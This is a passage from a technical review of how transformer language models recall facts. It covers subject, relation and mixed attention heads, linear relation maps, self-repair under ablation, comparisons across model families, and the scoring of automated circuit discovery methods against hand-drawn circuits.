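Relation heads attend to the words that state the relation. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the top tokens of the most important relation head include "games", "soccer" and "tennis", while "basketball" ranks 31st. To test whether such heads use the athlete's identity, Chughtai and colleagues patched the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one athlete into a prompt about another. On average, performance did not fall. In the same test with countries, the logit difference fell slightly.

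The MLP layers at the last token do something similar on a larger scale. Their summed output for the Jordan prompt favours "squash" and "skiing". For "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", it favours "Niger" and the first part of "Burkina Faso", and does not single out France. For some relations these MLP layers do depend on the subject, and the study does not explain those cases.

Mixed heads combine contributions from the subject and the relation. L22H15 adds 0.40 to the score for "basketball" from Jordan's name and 1.03 from the relation. From the relation alone, "games" scores slightly higher than "basketball", but "basketball" ranks first when the two contributions are added.

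Some of the relation's share may be information about Jordan that the relation tokens picked up earlier. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by blocking attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject. They compared the correct answer's rank in the relation's share before and after, for 18 combinations of head and prompt. The rank got worse in 11, improved in three and stayed the same in four, so the relation's share often included information about the subject.

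### A sum in which no part has the answer

The logits below are invented to show how the four kinds of component can together produce the right answer. Each row gives what one kind of component adds to the logits of four candidate tokens on the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

| Contribution | basketball | NBA | tennis | games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
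| Relation heads | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Mixed heads | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| MLP layers at the last token | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Total | 6.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.1 |

"Basketball" does not rank first in any of the four rows, but it has the highest total by a wide margin. If these were the only tokens, the softmax would give "basketball" a probability of 79 percent. Without the subject heads, the totals would be 4.2, 0.9, 3.8 and 4.0, and "basketball" would still come first, but with a probability of only 40 percent. Checking only whether the top answer changed would therefore suggest that the subject heads are unnecessary, while measuring the probability would reveal their effect.

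Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive when several components independently raise the correct answer's logit, the components favour meaningfully different sets of tokens, and their sum favours the correct answer even if some of them alone would not. Two identical heads would not qualify, because they favour the same tokens and only make the model more confident. Chughtai and colleagues give the example of a model that has to recognize multiples of 6. It could add 1 to the logit for "true" if a number is divisible by 2, add another 1 if it is divisible by 3, and always add 1.5 to the logit for "false". The logit for "true" would then be higher than the logit for "false" only for multiples of 6.

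The rankings in the real model fit this picture. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the three highest-scoring tokens are "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". Belgium is the wrong country, and Paris is the city where the tower stands. Chughtai and colleagues speculate that such near misses do little harm because the softmax turns a moderate lead in logits into a large lead in probability. Several shallow circuits whose outputs are added together may also be easier to learn than a single circuit with more steps.

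Across the dataset, 37 percent of the ten most important heads per prompt were subject heads, 33 percent were relation heads and 30 percent were mixed. Subject heads supplied 18 percent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 percent, mixed heads 27 percent and MLP layers 30 percent. These shares leave out several components that lowered the correct answer's logit. The researchers also removed the direct path from each kind of component to the output and measured how much the model's loss rose.

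| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| plays in the league called the | 170% | 97% | 186% | 105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Chughtai and colleagues write that every removal did significant harm, but the amount of harm varied enormously. For sports, removing the subject heads' direct path raised the loss only from 0.68 to about 0.79, perhaps because mixed heads also extract the sport from the athlete's name. The most important mechanism therefore depends on the relation, and an average over relations describes none of them well.

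### What becomes of selection

Geva and colleagues proposed that the relation reaches the last token and shapes the query there, so that a head copies the one attribute the prompt asks for. Chughtai and colleagues found heads like this, such as L17H2, which attends more to the subject when the prompt asks for a country or a city. But they found only a handful of cases, all involving countries, and regard the mechanism as relatively unimportant in their data. The word "sport" in the prompt mostly raises the model's scores for sports in general.

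More recent evidence supports selection. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time, using prompts that specify a date. It reports that changing the relation changes which heads read from the subject's last token, and that removing what the relation-sensitive heads read there could change the model's top answer. So the relation can influence how heads read the subject as well as add its own candidates. The two studies used different prompts, and neither settles how much each process contributes in general. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* suggests that the balance could differ between relations. It found that the range of answers a relation allows predicts how concentrated relation-specific features are in single heads.

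The measure can also hide part of the mechanism. In the IOI task, researchers usually measure the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Chughtai and colleagues point out that this isolates how the model picks the right name and leaves out how it predicts that a name should come next. For the athletes, the Google DeepMind team similarly measured the difference between two sports, so the effect of a relation head that raises both equally cancels out. An automated method using that measure would correctly omit relation heads, but its circuit would not explain why the model names a sport at all.

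### A small dataset and one main model

The evidence for these head types comes from 106 hand-written prompts covering ten relations, with 6 to 15 subjects per relation. Chughtai and colleagues found existing datasets unsuitable because they needed facts with one clear answer that could be identified by its first token. They excluded "The Eiffel Tower is in" because both "Paris" and "France" are correct, and they avoided prompts where the model could copy the answer from the subject's name. The remaining answers were mostly common words for sports, countries, cities and similar categories. For rarer answers, individual heads often contributed less. The study establishes that the mechanisms exist in this model, but the percentages could be quite different on a broader sample.

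Chughtai and colleagues also found all three types of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B when they looked at sports and countries. The types were less cleanly separated in Pythia 6.9B, the largest model. Its head L26H6 qualifies as a relation head for sports, yet it favours "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation. When the researchers stopped the relation tokens from attending to the name, the head favoured the same sports for every athlete. The model had evidently already copied the athlete's sport to the relation tokens. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits, so relation heads in other models may well depend on the subject too.

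### Relations as linear maps

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approached the problem without looking at individual heads. They asked whether everything the model does between the subject's vector and its answer could be replaced, for a given relation, by one linear map plus a constant:

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the vector at the subject's last token in some middle layer, and F(s) is the final vector from which the model predicts the answer. W is the average, over eight example facts, of how small changes in s change the final vector. The constant b is the average of what remains, F(s) − Ws. Because W underestimates how strongly the output changes, it is multiplied by a factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

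They tried this on 47 relations, from "plays the instrument" to the past tense of verbs, and kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Then they applied each map to new subjects and counted how often its top token matched the model's. They call this match rate faithfulness, but it differs from the faithfulness measured for circuits. For 48 percent of the relations, the map matched the model's answer for most subjects. The average match rate in GPT-J was 59 percent. For company CEOs, no linear method they tried reached more than 6 percent, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of dozens of companies.

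The maps worked far worse on the subject's raw embedding than on its vector in a middle layer. This supports subject enrichment, because it means the early layers put the attribute into a form that a simple map can extract.

Hernandez and colleagues also tested the maps causally. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". They inverted the map to calculate what to add to Miles Davis's vector to get "guitar" instead, then ran the model with the changed vector. Such edits produced the intended answer 81 percent of the time on average, which suggests that the model uses the directions the map identifies. But for almost every relation, the edits succeeded more often than the map matched the model, so here too a successful edit is weaker evidence than it seems.

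Some failures may come from how the map is estimated. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* reports linear encoding where this earlier approach found none, and attributes the difference to using more examples per relation and a different training objective. However, its maps are trained probes, which don't show that the model reads the information this way.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The match rate was 87.5 percent for the capitals of countries and 7.5 percent for people's fathers. They could largely predict which relations would work without using the relation. For each subject, they measured how strongly its vector prepares the model to give the answer after the neutral prompt "is known for". Over 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74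 with the match rate. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. On this evidence, whether a fact is linearly readable depends largely on how prominent it is in the subject's vector. This would explain the gap between capitals and fathers, since countries bring their capitals to mind but few people are known for their father.

Some of the scores also overstate or understate how well the maps work. For 54 of the 91 people in the relation about universities, the model's answer is the token "University", which a map can reproduce without encoding where anyone studied. The model may also confuse one person with another. For the actor Barry Sobel, Rohweder and colleagues found associations that fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. The 48 percent figure therefore describes one collection of relations and one way of scoring them, not a general property of facts.

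### What a relation-specific route would be

If the relation shapes the query, the model moves different information from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, along different routes, for "plays the sport of" than for "is from the country of". An automated method should then find different heads reading the name for each relation. In the additive account, many of the same heads read the name for both relations and promote the same facts. The relation-specific part comes from relation heads, MLP layers and part of what mixed heads do, and it raises the scores of a whole category of answers.

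A linear map describes a relation as a matrix and a constant without identifying the components that implement them, so it is compatible with either view of the heads. Chughtai and colleagues see their subject heads, which are linear once the attention weights are fixed, as natural examples of the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues had estimated.

A later experiment makes the linear maps easier to reconcile with the additive account. Rohweder and colleagues split each map into a constant and a subject-dependent part, then combined parts from different relations. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the complete map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. It also gave 12 correct capitals when its subject-dependent part was replaced with the one from the map for largest cities, while the constant alone gave none. For 24 athletes, the map for sports gave 22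 correct answers, and 21 with the subject-dependent part from the map for playing positions.

Most of the difference between the two relations is therefore in the constant, which is the same for every subject. The constant behaves much like relation heads, and the interchangeable part resembles subject heads that extract the same facts whatever the question. However, the samples are small, and the experiment recombines parts of an approximation rather than parts of the model.

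In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and concluded that the maps extract broad properties instead of distinct relations. For example, the maps from a capital city to its country and from a dish to its country both extract the property "country of". A component that an automated method finds for one relation may therefore serve related relations too, so finding it again for one of them would not be an error.

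### Why removing a component understates its role

When Chughtai and colleagues removed components, they cut only the direct path to the output, to keep later layers from compensating for the removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) had documented this compensation for factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, where a later attention layer often made up for part of a removed attention layer's contribution.

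They ran 1,209 CounterFact prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is the layer's direct logit attribution for the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that answer's logit falls when the layer is resample-ablated and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt the later layers that depend on it.

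The later layers account for the difference. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more to the answer. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the logit of "basketball" would appear to add only 0.6 in an ablation test.

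Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general cause, because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may sometimes damage components and so reward redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends the finding to single heads in several model families, and describes the repair as imperfect and noisy.

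Direct effects are an unreliable substitute. Early layers in the Chinchilla model had large total effects but almost no direct ones. A direct effect can also overstate a component's influence, since late MLP layers partly undo what attention layers add. On questions with several correct answers, *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) found that most attention heads both promote and suppress candidate answers. The shares reported for Pythia leave out this suppression because they add up only the helpful contributions.

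In many newer models, layers partly cancel each other's output even when no component has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the two contributions pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern, and the paper did not test Pythia. Additive recall may still hold in the newer families, but what one layer adds there may not last beyond the next, so a layer's direct contribution is a less reliable guide to its role.

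McGrath and colleagues came across self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. They warn that ranking components by total effect doesn't fully capture how the intact network works, though the ranking still carries some signal because the repair is incomplete. An algorithm that uses this ranking could drop L22H17 because other heads compensate when it is ablated. Its measurement of total effect would be accurate, but a hand analysis would keep the head because direct effects measure what it contributes in the intact network.

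## Whether the account holds in other models

The experiments behind the account used a few models released between 2019 and 2023, mainly GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 2.8B. Studies of newer models mostly find that the same two positions matter, the subject's last token in the early layers and the prompt's last token in the later ones. They agree less about which components are responsible for recall at those positions.

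### Early attention layers in Qwen

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* makes the broadest comparison, covering 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. Five belong to the GPT family, three to Llama and five to Qwen2.5. The other four are DeepSeek models, which are Qwen or Llama models trained further on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The paper's three experiments use 100 CounterFact prompts and focus on the subject's last token.

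In initial causal tracing of attention and MLP outputs, early MLP layers had large effects in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model built on it, early attention layers had the large effects instead.

The next experiment adapted Meng and colleagues' freezing test, keeping one layer's attention or MLP output at its corrupted value. For each kind of component, the researchers chose the layer where its effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restoration effect disappeared.

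| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, MLP layers matter far more than attention layers in all four models, including the two that had looked different.

In the last experiment, the researchers set the outputs of five consecutive attention or MLP layers to zero. They then measured a version of Geva and colleagues' attributes rate that also accepts words with similar meanings. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, the rate fell sharply when they zeroed early MLP layers. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, it also fell sharply when they zeroed early attention layers.

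The researchers trust this result more than the freezing test because information can take another route when they freeze a single attention layer. That objection is fair, but the freezing test measures the probability of the requested answer, while the attributes rate counts anything related to the subject. Zeroing early attention could also damage the model's representation of the name before it retrieves any facts, as seems to have happened in Pythia.

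A control experiment partly answers this concern. The researchers repeated the tracing with 100 single-token subjects, which have no name parts to join, and the early attention effect in Qwen remained. Early attention therefore seems to do more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL. But the evidence doesn't show that it replaces the MLP layers, and the entity neurons that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B were in early MLP layers.

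A model's family isn't enough to predict the pattern. GPT-2 Large also showed a clear contribution from early attention. In Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing early attention had a large effect, although causal tracing had shown no clear activity there. One of the DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. The researchers found no design feature that explained the differences. Llama-3.1-8B relies mainly on early MLP layers and Qwen2.5-14B on early attention, although their MLP layers are similar in width and they use the same type of attention.

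### Diffusion models and images

The two positions also appear in models that work quite differently from GPT-2. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found a peak at the subject's last token in diffusion models, though it was weaker than in ordinary language models. It was still weaker among facts that the models predicted with similar confidence. Removing MLP outputs pointed to the same early-to-middle layers at that token, so the result doesn't depend only on restoring activations.

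*Too Late to Recall* (2025) used attribution patching on text-only language models and on models that also accept images. In all the text-only models it tested, early MLP and attention layers both mattered at the subject's tokens. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used a similar pathway when a picture replaced the name, but three LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model, did not. Their underlying language models used early MLP layers to recall facts about a named entity, as the account describes, but the LLaVA models failed to use those layers when the entity appeared in an image.

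### When an MLP layer is many experts

Many large models now use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to only a few of the small MLPs, or experts, in a layer. If an experiment finds that a layer matters, it is still unclear whether one expert or several are responsible.

*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* used patching to examine this in two models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses eight of 128 experts per layer for each token, restoring the output of layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.90. One expert that was active for many facts accounted for about half of that increase. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses two of eight, the selected expert did worse than the other active one, but the two experts chosen by the router worked better together than other pairs did, on average. An automated method that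 always returns the single best expert would therefore describe only part of the mechanism in Qwen and misdescribe it in Mixtral. All the patches were at the last token of the prompt, so neither result tests enrichment.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, searched for experts that matter to individual facts. They asked the same question in 12 to 42 languages and compared the model's routing for correct and incorrect answers. They then switched off the identified experts, about 20 per question, and asked again. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters, got 48 percent of its previously correct answers wrong. When they instead switched off the experts identified for a different question, it got 7.3 percent wrong. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 35.5 and 7.4 percent.

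The selected experts were spread across the layers rather than concentrated in the early ones. This is only weak evidence against early enrichment, because Bandarkar and colleagues excluded the first five or six layers from the search and averaged the routing over all tokens. They also excluded the last few layers, so they could not have selected the expert in layer 44 that causal tracing had found in Qwen.

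The method also needs questions that the model gets wrong in some languages. Switching off experts was much less effective for facts that the model got right in more than 80 percent of languages, so the best-known facts, which most hand-traced studies use, may be the hardest to localize this way.

### More than one way to build recall

Theoretical work shows that a transformer can recall facts in several ways. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) studied a one-layer transformer that must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. They proved that the model can answer every question correctly if the number of parameters in either its attention heads or its MLP grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The model can store facts in both places, and more storage in one can make up for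 less in the other.

The construction uses the same kind of key–value matrix as the one from the 1970s, but with random keys. If the keys had to be at exact right angles to each other, a matrix for vectors of length d could store at most d pairs. With random keys, the right answer only has to score higher than the others, and the matrix can store roughly d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors. For vectors of length 1,000, this raises the limit from a thousand pairs towards a million.

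*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* describes a model that stores no facts in either the attention heads or the MLP. Each subject's embedding contains a short code for every attribute, so Jordan's might have one block for his sport and another for his country. The MLP only has to select the right block. A simplified version of the gate for relation j is

output(j) = max(0, a(j) − B(1 − r(j)))

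where a(j) is a number in the code for that attribute, between 0 and B, and r(j) is 1 if the prompt asks for relation j and 0 if it doesn't. The requested code passes through unchanged, and the others become zero. A set of attention heads, one for each relation, can do the same job without an MLP.

Training can produce such a solution. The researchers trained a one-layer model on random facts about 4,096 subjects, then froze everything except the subject embeddings. They calculated new embeddings to encode a completely new set of facts, and the model answered many of the questions correctly without retraining, so the MLP had learned to select attributes regardless of what they were.

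Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built MLPs that store chosen facts, placed one in a one-layer transformer and later replaced it with one that stored different facts. The model then gave the new facts, while its loss on unrelated tokens rose by only about 3 percent. They also found a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can store and how easily the rest of the transformer can use them.

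Removing the MLP should break recall in both of these models, but only the second stores the facts in its MLP. An automated method that ranks components by ablation could therefore select the MLP in both cases. This result would correctly identify the MLP as necessary, but it wouldn't show where the facts are stored. Swapping the embeddings or the MLP distinguishes the two models, but only because the researchers know how each one encodes its facts.

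The same ambiguity affects larger models. Hochman and colleagues note that a layer the model can't skip might retrieve part of a fact, prepare the subject's vector for retrieval, or convert the result into a usable form. An edit at any of these steps might succeed, which they think could explain the mismatch between tracing and editing.

### Components that change during training

Even in a single model, the components that contribute to recall change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B with the finished model, using 160 facts from ten relations. For each predicted token, they worked backwards from the output and kept the connections whose contribution exceeded a threshold.

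Each of the model's 1,024 attention heads was classified by the tokens it helped to predict. General heads contributed throughout the sentence, while more specialized heads contributed mainly to the answers for one relation or one fact. Between the first training snapshot and the finished model, the number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, general heads from 94 to 233, and fact-specific heads from 11 to 99.

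General heads were the most stable, keeping their role from one snapshot to the next 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for relation-specific heads and 48 percent for fact-specific heads. Of all the heads that were fact-specific in either the last snapshot or the finished model, about a fifth were fact-specific in both. However, this comparison spans most of the training, since the last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the finished model had seen more than 2.5 trillion. Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier or later layers.

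The MLP layers looked steadier. Most had a general role throughout, although many temporarily became relation-specific when accuracy passed 80 percent. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this stability may come from their method. They treated each MLP layer as one component, so its neurons could change without changing the layer's role, and they used a much higher threshold for MLP layers than for heads.

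The model learned locations sooner than names. Relations with answers such as cities and countries, a group in which Hakimi and colleagues included sports, reached 80 percent accuracy after about 104 billion tokens. Relations whose answer is an author, a chief executive or a film director took about 293 billion. The correct name was often among the model's ten most likely tokens before it ranked first. This resembles a stage that Nichani and colleagues derived for a simplified transformer, which first learns what kind of answer a relation takes and only later which answer belongs to the subject. The heads changed in a similar overall pattern for both groups, but names involved more heads and more changes of role in the middle layers.

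These results concern contributions to the output, since the team did not ablate or patch the heads. They also can't be compared directly with the heads found in Pythia, because the tracing method doesn't work on models whose attention and MLP layers run in parallel.

### Prompts outside the standard form

The account describes a prompt that names a subject and asks for one stored fact. A question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" requires two facts. The wife's name isn't in the prompt, so the model has no subject token at which to look up her mother in the usual way.

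*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives two ways for a transformer to answer questions that chain several relations without writing out the intermediate steps. The model can look up one person per layer, with a large MLP in each layer, or the subject's embedding can encode the answer to every possible chain, which is 1,000 chains per subject for ten relations and three steps. If the model outputs each intermediate answer, one small layer is enough, because every step becomes a single-fact question. These results are proofs about constructed models. The paper also cites experiments suggesting that language models sometimes compute the intermediate answer internally and sometimes reach the final answer without representing it.

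A prompt can also leave the relation unstated, as in "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer can learn to handle such prompts while the MLP that stores its facts stays fixed. Attention combines each subject with its answer, the MLP recovers the relation from the pair, and the model outputs the relation before looking up the final answer. This model gets the relation from the example pairs, whereas in the standard account it comes from words such as "plays the sport of".

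Longer prompts may contain the answer. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested facts supplied in the prompt, such as a dog's name being Pepper, in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B. Patching the vector at "dog" recovered none of the effect, while patching the vector at "Pepper" recovered all of it until the late layers. An automated method that selected the position of "Pepper" would be right, even though its result would contradict the account of stored facts.

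### What to establish in each new model

The largest model in these studies is GLM-4.5-Air, and the experiments on it did not separate enrichment from extraction. None of the studies tests those steps in a 2026 frontier model. Anthropic has traced factual prompts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, but with a different method.

Before using the account as a reference in a new model, researchers need to check that their interventions work on that model's architecture. Some layers in Qwen3.5-2B, for example, merge all earlier tokens into one running state, so attention knockout has no separate connection between two positions to cut. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers also have to decide whether the reference should name a layer, an expert or a group of experts.

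Researchers then need to find the decisive subject token and measure attention and MLP layers separately there. One test isn't enough when results differ as much as those from Qwen. If freezing and zeroing give different results, the reference should accept both attention and MLP layers until another experiment explains the difference.

The layer range depends on what the researchers want to locate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the test by Hochman and colleagues points to the early layers as the place where the vector contains enough for the model to answer. Linear probes in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* read the attribute most accurately about three quarters of the way through the same model. Researchers should compare an automated method for locating the lookup with Hochman and colleagues' result.

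Researchers also have to identify the extracting heads again for each relation, in the exact checkpoint they plan to test. Until then, they can use a list of heads from GPT-2 XL or Pythia to guide their search, but they can't use it to show that an automated method has chosen the wrong heads.

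## Scoring automated circuit discovery against hand-drawn circuits

For a few tasks other than factual recall, researchers have traced whole circuits by hand and listed every attention head in them. Since 2023, developers of automated methods have tested their methods against these circuits by running them on the same model and task and counting how many of the published components or connections they return. This makes methods easy to compare, but the scores are only as reliable as the published circuits.

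### Pruning one connection at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge connects each component to every later component that reads its output from the residual stream. To remove an edge, ACDC gives the receiving component the output that the sender produced on a corrupted prompt. For the IOI task, the corrupted prompt has the same form but uses three distinct names.

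The algorithm starts at the output, tests every edge that enters a node, and then moves back towards the input. It deletes an edge permanently if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

where G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph, D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, averaged over the prompts, and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the remaining graph has a divergence of 0.20. If removing one edge raises this to 0.22, ACDC deletes the edge. If removing the next raises it from 0.22 to 0.35, that edge stays. Each test starts from the graph as already pruned, so many small losses can add up.

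The order of the tests can also affect the result. If two heads deliver the same information and either one is enough, ACDC can delete the first without any loss. The second then becomes essential, so the finished circuit contains only one of the two. Conmy and colleagues found that the order changed their results on one task.

### Ranking all connections at once

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. A small IOI run took eight minutes on one A100 processor, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with a gradient-based estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, gives each edge the score

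score(e) = |(e_corrupted − e_clean) · g|

where e_clean and e_corrupted are the activations the edge carries on the two prompts, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation on the clean prompt. If an edge carries the single number 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is −0.4, the estimated change is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 and the score is 1.2. The researchers average the scores over many pairs of prompts, sort the edges, and keep the top k.

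The method can't use KL divergence as its output measure. On the clean run, the model's divergence from itself is zero, which is the lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues used task-specific measures instead, such as the logit difference.

Edge attribution patching estimated the true patching effects poorly in the one task where its scores were checked closely. The scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in those effects across edges and overstated them roughly twofold. The method also scores each edge with all the others intact. If either of two heads is enough for the task, it may rank both low and drop both, whereas ACDC would keep one. Self-repair among attention heads makes such cases likely.

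### The published circuit as the answer key

Conmy and colleagues took their reference circuits from five tasks. The first three were IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. In Greater-Than, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In Docstring, a four-layer model without MLP layers predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The other two tasks used tiny transformers that the tracr compiler built to run known programs. One computes the proportion of x's in a list, and the other reverses a list. None of the five tasks tests factual recall, so the comparison by Syed and colleagues, which used the first three, doesn't cover it either.

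Both teams counted an edge as correct if it belonged to the published circuit. They varied the threshold or the number of edges kept, and plotted the share of circuit edges found against the share of other edges wrongly included. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect method and about 0.5 for random ranking. The table gives the area for ACDC under different settings.

| Task | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, task measure | Zero ablation, KL divergence | Zero ablation, task measure |
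|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Proportion (compiled) | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| Reverse (compiled) | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

The settings affect the score more than the choice of algorithm does. With corrupted prompts and KL divergence, ACDC scored 0.869 on IOI, and two rival methods scored 0.823 and 0.789. Switching ACDC to zero ablation lowered its score to 0.539. No setting is best on every task, since zero ablation gave a perfect result on both compiled programs.

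Syed and colleagues found that edge attribution patching had the largest area under the curve on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. This is odd, because edge attribution patching gives only a poor approximation of what ACDC measures directly. Agreement with a human circuit is evidently not a good test of how accurately a method estimates causal effects. On Docstring, the match improved further when they ran ACDC on the edges that edge attribution patching had kept.

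A method can score a large area under the curve and still include many wrong edges. The IOI reference circuit contains 1,041 of roughly 32,000 edges. A method that includes 3 percent of the remaining edges looks good on the curve, but it has added more than 900 wrong edges, almost as many as the circuit contains.

### Errors in the answer key

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their "ground-truth" circuits are not fully reliable. Some of the edges are guesses that no one had tested individually. The original IOI study had sorted 26 heads into groups and described which groups feed which, so Conmy and colleagues made a list of edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next. For Greater-Than, the connections from early layers implied by the published description would have made up more than half of the circuit, so they kept only the ones from early MLP layers and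 called this a compromise.

The hand-drawn Docstring circuit has 37 edges, which the human analysts had suggested were the most important but lacked the software to test. When Conmy and colleagues ran this circuit on its own, it scored the correct variable name 1.6 logits below the wrong ones on average, whereas the full model scored it 0.48 above. An ACDC circuit with 34 edges closely matched the hand-drawn one and did about as badly, at −1.7. A larger ACDC circuit with 258 edges reached 0.58 and came much closer to the full model in KL divergence. Larger circuits usually do better because they remove less of the model, but at least 221 of those 258 edges count as errors when scored against the hand-drawn circuit.

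Some of the disagreements were about which heads belonged in the circuit, and ACDC was sometimes right about these. In the Docstring model, it found head 1.0 (head 0 in layer 1), which the analysts had left off their main list of eight heads but added later because it improved their circuit's performance. ACDC also left out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which the analysts had included although these heads do nothing relevant on these prompts. But it also missed head 1.2, a minor supporting head that appeared only in larger circuits.

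The IOI result is harder to judge. In the run that Conmy and colleagues highlight, ACDC returned nine heads, all of them among the 26 in the human circuit. It missed the negative heads, which lower the score of the correct name. With a much lower threshold, it kept 443 edges and found negative heads, but also heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that the analysts had not listed. These count as errors when scored against the human circuit, but that comparison can't determine whether the analysts missed them.

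### A worked example with missing edges

Imagine a model with 100 edges. A human analyst has drawn a circuit of 10, and method A returns 12, of which 7 are in the human circuit. Precision is the share of returned edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the method returns:

precision = 7/12 = 58 percent
recall = 7/10 = 70 percent

Now suppose that 3 of the 5 supposedly false edges are real and the analyst missed them. The true circuit then has 13 edges, and method A has found 10 of them:

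precision = 10/12 = 83 percent
recall = 10/13 = 77 percent

The human circuit also contains 10 of the 13 true edges, so the method found as many true edges as the analyst did, but it included two wrong ones.

The edges the analyst missed would not change the ranking if they lowered every method's score by the same amount. But suppose method B also returns 12 edges, including 8 from the human circuit and none of the 3 that the analyst missed.

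| Method | Precision against the human circuit | Recall against the human circuit | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58% | 70% | 83% | 77% |
| B | 67% | 80% | 67% | 62% |

Method B can score higher than Method A against the human circuit but lower against the true one. This can easily happen if B relies on the same kind of patching as the analyst and so misses the same edges.

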